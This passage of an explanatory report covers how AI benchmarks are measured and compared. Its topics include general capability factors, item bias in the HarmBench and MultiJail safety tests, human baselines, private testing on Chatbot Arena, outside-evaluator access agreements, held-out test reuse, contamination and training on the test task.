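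About 9% of the variance in scores was associated with the contributor who submitted the model, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of post-training. This shows that entries from the same contributor resemble each other, but it doesn't measure cheating, because "contributor" combines several factors, including training data, tuning and documentation.

Hardy and colleagues then asked how dependably performance rises with size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the reliability of this slope as

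R = β² / (β² + variance of the slope)

where β is the average slope and the variance is how much the slope differs from one context to another. For ordinary benchmark scores R was 0.53, so the slope varied about as much as its own average size. For the general factor it was 0.97. They caution that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. The first includes differences between benchmarks, which account for 30% of the instability, while the general factor leaves benchmark-specific differences out by construction. It would be wrong to conclude that the statistical model had removed nearly half the noise from the same quantity.

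Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order that correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. A choice from the very top of such a list is therefore likely to depend heavily on how the scores are combined.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns took 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and analysed their scores on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance and rose with size. His "structured capabilities model" instead assumes that size influences several capabilities, which then produce the scores,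 with some error. Using it, he found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first involved simple tasks such as counting objects, and the third involved keeping track of changes over many steps.

The results support his suspicion less than they seem to. His new analysis made two changes at once. It added size, and it also rescaled the scores so that each capability affected them through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With the rescaling alone, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same. The dominant factor therefore broke up because of the curve, not because of size. Kearns also removed the effect of size from the scores directly, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If the tasks agreed merely because some models are bigger, it should have fallen much further. (Parameters are only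 one aspect of scale, and a small model with a great deal of training data can beat a larger one, so a fuller measure might explain more.)

Adding size gave a better balance between fit and complexity. The structured model's average error in predicting held-out tasks was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

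If most capability benchmarks share a general factor, an evaluator can use it to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method adapts item response theory (IRT) by treating a whole benchmark much like a single test item with its own difficulty, and it estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and the models' abilities together.

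Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new one scores 50% on a hard benchmark, and a third scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. With a discrimination of 1 for both benchmarks, the formula puts the third model 2 units above the old one, because σ(2) = 0.88, and the new model 1 unit above the third, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one.

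A combined scale is useful because individual benchmarks become too easy as models improve. An old model might score zero on a hard benchmark and a new model 100% on an easy one, so neither benchmark could cover the whole period. Using the combined scale, Epoch AI found that capabilities rose roughly linearly over time, although the method did not use dates.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index to study how far the models in academic papers lag behind the best ones. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The index combines coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing into a single number, so it can't show that a model gained in coding and lost in writing. The scores also depend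 on the linking models. If the third model above had trained on the easy benchmark's answers, its 88% would be too high, the benchmark would seem easier than it is, and the old model's rating would be too low.

To check whether a conclusion depends on the index, researchers can repeat the analysis with another scale. *Frontier Lag* did this with user votes from Chatbot Arena and with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and its two main capability-gap results kept the same direction.

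### What a general factor shows

A general factor shows that models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. This is useful for prediction, but it can happen without anything in the models that should be called general intelligence. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark draws equally on a random 60 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60 = 0.6. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability.

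Nor does it show that narrower abilities don't exist. Suppose two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.80, a reasoning test and a knowledge test have one of 0.72, and all of them have a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. The first two figures look nearly the same. But the correlation that remains after removing general ability is

(r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²)

which is 0.28 for the two reasoning tests and −0.01 for reasoning and knowledge. The reasoning tests do have something of their own in common. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general ability in this way, and suggest it for future work. Until someone does, their results show that the usual scores don't separate reasoning from knowledge, but not that the two are the same thing in a language model.

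The strength of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Desai and colleagues' open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and nearly any benchmark will rank the largest of those above the smallest. If general ability varies among all models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. Among the leading models, general ability might vary by only 3 points, and the correlation between the same benchmarks would be 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26. A general score can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but a firm choosing between two leading models will learn much more from tests that resemble its own work.

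## Making comparisons fair

A coding test that closely resembles a firm's work can still favor one model. Some items may suit one developer's models for reasons unrelated to programming. A translated test may no longer measure what the original did. When a model is compared with human programmers, the humans may have less time or worse tools. The organization running the test may also give some developers more chances than others.

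### Items that favor some systems

Suppose 20 models have the same overall coding ability, ten from developer X and ten from developer Y. On one item they do very differently:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| X's models | 9 | 1 |
| Y's models | 4 | 6 |

Testing specialists call this differential item functioning (DIF), which means that systems from different groups pass an item at different rates despite having equal ability. Ability must be equal because if X's models were better at programming, they would pass most items more often, and a higher pass rate on this item would not be a sign of a problem with it.

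The usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of passing are 9 to 1 for X's models and 4 to 6 for Y's, which gives a ratio of (9/1) / (4/6) = 13.5. When models differ in ability, evaluators can use the Mantel-Haenszel method. They sort the models into bands of similar ability, make a table for each band, and combine the tables:

odds ratio = Σ(X passes × Y fails / n) / Σ(X fails × Y passes / n)

Here n is the number of models in a band. If a weaker band also has ten models from each developer, and five of X's and one of Y's pass, the combined ratio is (54/20 + 45/20) / (4/20 + 5/20) = 11.

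With only 20 models, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A benchmark with 200 such items would produce about 11 false alarms even if no item favored anyone. Evaluators therefore need a stricter cutoff when they screen a whole benchmark.

Someone has to read a flagged item to find out whether it's unfair. X's models may have been trained on it, which would be a good reason to remove it. But it may test a real part of programming that X's models happen to be good at, and removing it would then make the test worse.

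DIF analysis also misses a bias that affects every item equally. If the harness rejects Y's code for missing markers equally often on every task, Y's estimated ability falls along with its score on each task. The evaluator then matches Y's models with weaker models from X, so no item shows an unusual difference between them.

### The HarmBench audit

Stanford's HELM Safety averages five safety benchmarks into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether any of the five measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four looked like candidates, but the models' mean pass rates on three of those were between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

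The audit covered 81 models and 398 items. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two LLM judges had graded each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect safety score.

They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of item response theory to the rest, and compared how well each version predicted the hidden results. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a version gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693.

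| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One ability, one parameter per item | 0.330 |
| One ability, three parameters per item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities without labels | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 |

The first row makes a single ability look worse than it should. The one-parameter version is the two-parameter version with all slopes equal, so the two-parameter version should have been able to do about as well. Its 0.470 probably reflects trouble estimating the slopes. A better comparison is between the best version with one ability (0.322) and the version with three (0.258). The typical probability given to the actual result rose from roughly 72% to 77%. The version with three abilities also did better in all five random splits of the data.

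Much of the difference seems to come from copyright. The abilities for direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized, so a model can't recite a book it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293.

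The researchers then looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They used simulations to set a cutoff that would flag any items only 5% of the time if the developer made no difference. Thirteen items exceeded the cutoff when models were matched on overall refusal, but only one did when they were matched on refusal of the relevant type of request. A second method flagged 17 items with the first kind of matching and two with the second.

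Matching models by their average score can make sound test items seem to favor one developer. Suppose developer X's models refuse 90% of dangerous requests and 50% of copyright requests, while developer Y's refuse 70% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, all the models score 70%, so an evaluator treats them as equally able. The dangerous requests then seem to favor X, and the copyright requests seem to favor Y. If the evaluator instead compares X's models with others that refuse 90% of dangerous requests, the dangerous requests no longer seem to favor X. Before deleting items that seem to favor a developer, evaluators should check whether the score they used for matching combines measures of different things.

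The audit doesn't prove that this happened in HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were testing, so matching models on those abilities can hide real differences between developers. If one company trained its models to refuse every copyright request, the analysis would record that as high copyright ability. The 11 Anthropic models also share training methods, so they are not 11 independent cases.

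Closed models scored 0.776 on average and open models 0.507, but no item showed DIF between the two groups. A large gap in scores is therefore no evidence that the items are biased, and removing items wouldn't be a sensible way to close it.

### Whether a test means the same in every language

A model may do worse on a translated safety test because its safeguards are weaker in that language or because the translation changed the requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a Stanford study written for that year's Conference on Language Modeling. They used MultiJail, which has 315 requests in each of ten languages, to test 16 models from five developers. They ran the models at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations, each of which answered every request ten times.

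Their formula adds three language effects to the usual one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

As before, θ is the model's general level of safety, β is the request's difficulty in English and α is the slope. The new terms are all zero in English:

- δ is how much safer this model is in the other language.
- γ is how much harder that language makes every request, for every model.
- τ is how much harder this one request becomes in that language, for every model. It measures DIF between languages.

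If α is 1, θ is 1.5 and β is 0, the model answers safely 82% of the time in English. If it answers the same request safely only 50% of the time in Swahili, δ could be −1.5, or γ or τ could be 1.5. The evaluator needs other results to tell which. If this model does worse on most Swahili requests and other models don't, its own safeguards are weaker in Swahili. If every model has trouble with this request in Swahili but not with others, something about the request has probably changed.

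Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale using the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages. This method can't detect a fault that affects the whole translation. If the translator softened every request equally, γ would change, and the results wouldn't show why.

GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations and all four of DeepSeek's. Those 22 represent far fewer separate models, since each model was tested at several settings. Still, the gap in Grok was large, with unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. A check found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, so a failure to understand the requests is unlikely to explain its lower rate in Bengali.

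Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations had a large effect. Among the most extreme values, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" turned into "warm a car". Native speakers reviewed another 30 requests that had extreme values but were translated well, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI. A high τ is therefore a good reason to ask a native speaker to check a request, but it doesn't show that the translation is bad.

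The list of suspicious requests also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other languages, any two lists of the 100 highest values shared only about 55 entries on average. Some requests were questionable in every language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one asking how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, which a model gets credit for safety by refusing to answer.

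Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor in MultiJail. Their rule was to use a single ability if the first factor explained more than three times as much variance as the second, and the ratio was 7.4. The three HarmBench abilities would also pass this rule, because the correlations between them would give a ratio of about 3.9. A test can therefore pass and still lose useful information when reduced to one score, so the MultiJail result doesn't necessarily contradict the HarmBench audit.

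Translation also changes capability tests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ranked 250 mathematics problems by difficulty in each of 11 languages, using results from 102 models. A typical problem's rank had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across languages, compared with about 72 if the rankings had been random. Difficulty carries over only partly, and discrimination (how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones) hardly at all. An evaluator who picks the most discriminating items in English can't assume that their translations will make a good short test in Telugu.

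### Comparing models with people

Suppose the firm announces that model A is a better programmer than human engineers because it scored 80% on tasks where they averaged 70%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists details that would help readers judge such a claim, since any of them could change the firm's conclusion. Under the standard, a developer should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

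If only ten engineers took part and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average engineer's score would be about 59% to 81%, so the firm couldn't confidently say A is better than the average engineer. Even with 1,000 participants, the result would apply only to people like them. Testing students can't show that A is better than experienced engineers, and engineers who specialize in web pages may do badly on database tasks that a database engineer would find easy.

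Time can matter even more. Engineers might solve 50% of the tasks with half an hour for each and 90% with a day for each. A would beat them at the half-hour limit but lose to them at the one-day limit. Both results are worth publishing, because the firm may care about quick fixes as well as difficult projects.

Tools and incentives also affect whether a comparison is fair. If A can run its code and correct mistakes before submitting it, the engineers should be able to as well. Engineers paid a flat fee for finishing may give up early on hard tasks, while a bonus for each correct solution would give them a reason to keep trying. Elicitation matters for people too, so the comparison is unfair if the firm spends a month improving A's prompts but gives its engineers a confusing web form.

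The two scores must also summarize performance in the same way. If the firm gives A three attempts at each task and counts the best one, it shouldn't compare that result with the engineers' average on a single attempt.

However, conditions shouldn't always be identical. To learn whether A could replace its engineers, the firm should let them use their normal documentation and ask colleagues for help, even if A can't. It should remove both if it wants to learn whether people can solve a certain kind of puzzle without help.

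Some scores depend on a human baseline, so an error in the baseline affects every model's score. METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take skilled people. If those people were new to the code and took twice as long as its regular maintainers would, the time horizon would be twice as long as one based on the maintainers' times. This would hardly affect a comparison between two models, but it would matter a great deal to anyone estimating how much of the maintainers' work a model could do.

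When developers can't arrange a human test, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why and to provide another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that they included many of its recommended details inconsistently and that all three omitted a few.

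### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena rates models using its users' votes between anonymous answers. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers were not treated alike in practice, because some had been testing many unreleased versions in private and publishing a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

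Choosing the best of many versions raises the expected score partly through luck and partly because voters probably do like the chosen version better. Suppose 27 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of ten points, and chance in the voting adds an error with the same standard deviation. The highest observed rating will on average be about 28 points above the mean. Roughly 14 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes arrive. The other 14 reflect real differences between the versions and will remain.

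Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects a model's rating by entering the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the two ratings of the same model were within each other's margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between the two results will choose the higher one. Arena had a better argument against the researchers' simulations. One simulation suggested a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but that figure depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero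 as fresh votes came in.

The estimate of zero covers only luck. Arena accepts that private testing also helps developers find their best model, and rightly considers this useful, but a company with 27 versions to try benefits much more than one with a single version. Arena says that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, but Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address developers picking their best score and hiding the rest.

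The two sides also disagreed about how much open models benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and Arena answered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The researchers counted models with public weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two categories together come to 38.6%. Their complaint about individual companies is stronger. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, which they could use to improve their models. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models.)

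Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), Arena, then called LMArena, promised to publish a list of retired models and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had enough new votes. Models with higher scores still appeared in more contests at that time. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models normally had an equal chance of appearing, with some exceptions for new and leading ones.

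That policy also requires developers who use Arena for an early public release to confirm in writing that the model they enter is the one they will release. Meta had caused confusion by entering a version of Llama 4 customized to please voters, as Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

But Arena did not adopt the researchers' two main proposals, which were to publish every private result and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several versions and shares their results only with the developer. The new votes remove the luck from a published score, but readers still can't tell whether the score belongs to a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

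### Who tests, who pays and who gets access

Testers may unintentionally treat a competitor's model unfairly because they know less about how to set it up. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic admitted its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, particularly on tasks with external tools. An outside evaluator has no model of its own to favor, but it usually depends on the developer for access.

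Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during training or while a company uses a model internally. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

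Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Only METR has Anthropic's highest level of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

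OpenAI followed in November with an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the firms can receive unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. The most detailed terms available are for Apollo Research, which announced its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

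| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
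| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Critics say that OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI hasn't met the promise. His post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what employees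 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Paying evaluators creates a conflict of interest, which is a separate problem from access. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but a company can still choose which evaluators to invite back.

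Even excellent evaluators can produce an unfair comparison if they have different access to the systems. Suppose two companies' systems each have ten serious faults. Evaluators inside one company find eight, while evaluators who see only the other's finished model find two, so the more open company looks four times worse. Apollo Research's reports are to include the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers tell a system that passed an inspection from one that nobody could fully inspect.

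## What happens when developers aim at a test

Full access to a company's systems doesn't protect an evaluator from a developer who has prepared for the test. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and can usually download those benchmarks. The traditional protection in machine learning is a held-out test set, made up of items that are not used to build the model.

### Why a held-out test works

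Suppose the firm draws its 200 tasks at random from its log, and no developer has seen them. The chance that a model's score on n such items differs from its accuracy on the whole log by more than ε is then at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

This result, Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any model as long as the items are independent and each mark lies between 0 and 1. If the firm tests k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

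ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

So with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the k scores is off by more than ε. The table gives ε for δ = 0.05.

| Models | 200 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 16.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 20.9 points | 3.0 points |

Developers can evaluate a great many models on a large test, because k appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. With 200 items, the margin is wide even for one model, partly because the bound allows for the worst case. The usual 95% interval for A was narrower, at about ±5.5 points.

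But this guarantee holds only if developers fix all k models before seeing any of the scores. In practice, they test a model and use its score to decide what to build next.

As an extreme example, suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject fills in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin. Most of the sheets score close to 50%. The coin tosser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then makes a combined sheet by answering each question the way most of the sheets now do. On average, the combined sheet will score about 71%, although the same person would get only 50% on new questions. This 21-point error exceeds the 14-point bound that would apply to 102 sheets fixed in advance.

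In the worst case, the error for models chosen in this way grows in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n). Even without tossing coins, a developer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops the others also learns about the particular items, which is called adaptive reuse.

The test's operator can slow overfitting by revealing less about the results. The Ladder, an algorithm by the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far, so the coin tosser would learn almost nothing from submitting a hundred answer sheets that score near 50%. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes another method, which lets developers access the test only through a differentially private algorithm. Such algorithms typically add noise so that no single item has much influence on the result.

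### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories, had neither protection, and researchers tuned their models on the same test images for almost ten years. To find out how much damage this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to check them.

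Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, a much older model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one, a slope just above 1. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the slope was 1.69. If adaptive reuse had caused later models' higher scores, their gains should have shrunk on the new images, giving a slope below 1.

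Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They built three versions of the new test, all with correctly labeled images from the same pool, but varied how many workers had agreed that an image belonged to its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement.

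The experiment can't rule out every kind of adaptive reuse. If tuning had inflated every model's score by five points, the slope would be unchanged. It is also unclear why ImageNet showed so little sign of overfitting. Researchers may have behaved roughly like the Ladder, by paying attention only to clear improvements, or their standard training methods may produce too few distinct models for anyone to find one that fits the test by luck.

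### Three ways to prepare for a test

Adaptive reuse is only one of the ways a developer can gain from knowing a test. Each leaves a different pattern in the scores.

| | What happens | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test items or their answers are in the training data | The model does much worse on fresh items of the same kind, while models that hadn't seen the old items do about as well as before |
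| Adaptive reuse | The developer chooses versions by their scores on the test | Successive versions gain less on a fresh test than on the old one |
| Training on the test task | The developer trains on similar questions or in the same format | The advantage remains on fresh items, but shrinks when the format changes or every model gets the same practice |

Suppose model A scores 80% on the firm's published tasks and 60% on new ones, while model B scores 75% and 73%. If the new tasks were harder, B's score should have fallen by more than two points, so contamination of A's training data is a likely explanation. If both scores had fallen by 15 points, the new tasks would probably be harder, as in the ImageNet replication.

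Developers can also search the training data for test items. But *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for matching text can miss paraphrases, and that contamination can arrive through other datasets derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It excluded the reference answers, so it would miss a document that contained only an answer. Such a check also cannot cover what the underlying model learned before the developers added their own tasks.

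Developers can train a model on a test's task without including any test items in the training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, kept the top 10% of the text for training. This may produce a better model, but it makes comparison with a model trained on ordinary text harder to interpret.

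In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured how large the effect can be. They tested 56 base models, which have not been further trained as chatbots, on MMLU and on the word problems in GSM8K. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test.

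Practice might have hidden a real difference, so the researchers also tested whether practice alone could create a lead. Some of the older models scored 9 and 22 points higher with practice than the same models did without it. Giving all the models further practice removed those leads too.

Changing the question format helped to separate practice from contamination. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and take the most probable one, without showing the model a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. On MMLU, removing the list of options made the lead nearly vanish. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.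 The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more.

The improvement can still be useful. A customer who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions benefits from the practice, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating. The newer models could also be cheaper to use. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar amounts of training compute, and its smaller size makes it much cheaper to run.

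### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they recommend giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, training a separate version of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in total.

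They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With practice, it was 0.76, or about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

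The new rankings don't seem to be just a product of the extra training. Before any practice, the researchers had measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. Among base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the rankings after practice (τ = 0.78). But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the agreement could be much weaker among models of similar size, as with the general factor.

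The remedy also shows only which model would be best after further training. This helps a firm that plans to adapt a model to its own code, but not one that will use A or B without further training. Evaluators shouldn't use it to compare how often released models refuse harmful requests, because training every model to refuse would remove the difference they want to measure.

There are also practical obstacles, since many benchmarks have no training data and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs no training data and also brings the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together. The evaluator must still be able to change the model, however.

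### Good rankings, poor measurements

Hardt, who worked on both of these papers, sees such results as a reason to keep using benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses the usual criticisms, including that researchers may overfit to a test and that results transfer badly to the real world. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test sets private, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field advanced anyway.

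His explanation, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares the book's title, is that rankings carry over to other data even when scores don't. The ImageNet replication is one example. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images made to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Researchers could therefore rely on ImageNet to choose which design to develop further, even though its percentages meant little elsewhere.

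Hardt doesn't claim that this stability extends automatically to language models. Besides unequal practice, he points to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models A and B by their average position on five tasks. A beats B on three and B beats A on two, so A leads with an average position of 1.4, against 1.6 for B. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks A won, but on the other two it comes second, behind B and ahead of A. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

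For safety, even a perfect ranking may not be enough. Suppose three models give dangerous help in 1%, 2% and 4% of test conversations, and in real use each does so five times as often. The test ranks them correctly, but if a regulator allows at most 3%, the first two models pass even though their real rates are 5% and 10%.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes benchmarks that guide developers from benchmarks that certify a system as ready. A developer who misreads a benchmark may waste a training run, but when a regulator relies on a flawed one, the people harmed usually had no part in the testing. Regulators also find it harder than companies to try out a system before deciding, and developers will optimize for whatever limit regulators write into a rule.

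The two positions are compatible, since Hardt also says that accuracy figures don't replicate from one dataset to another. For example, the best ImageNet model would have met an 80% accuracy requirement on the original images and failed it on the new ones, while remaining one of the best models available. Koyejo adds that the replication shows only that rankings can hold when the test changes, and that they can be distorted directly if some models have had more practice for the test than others.

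### When nearly every answer is right

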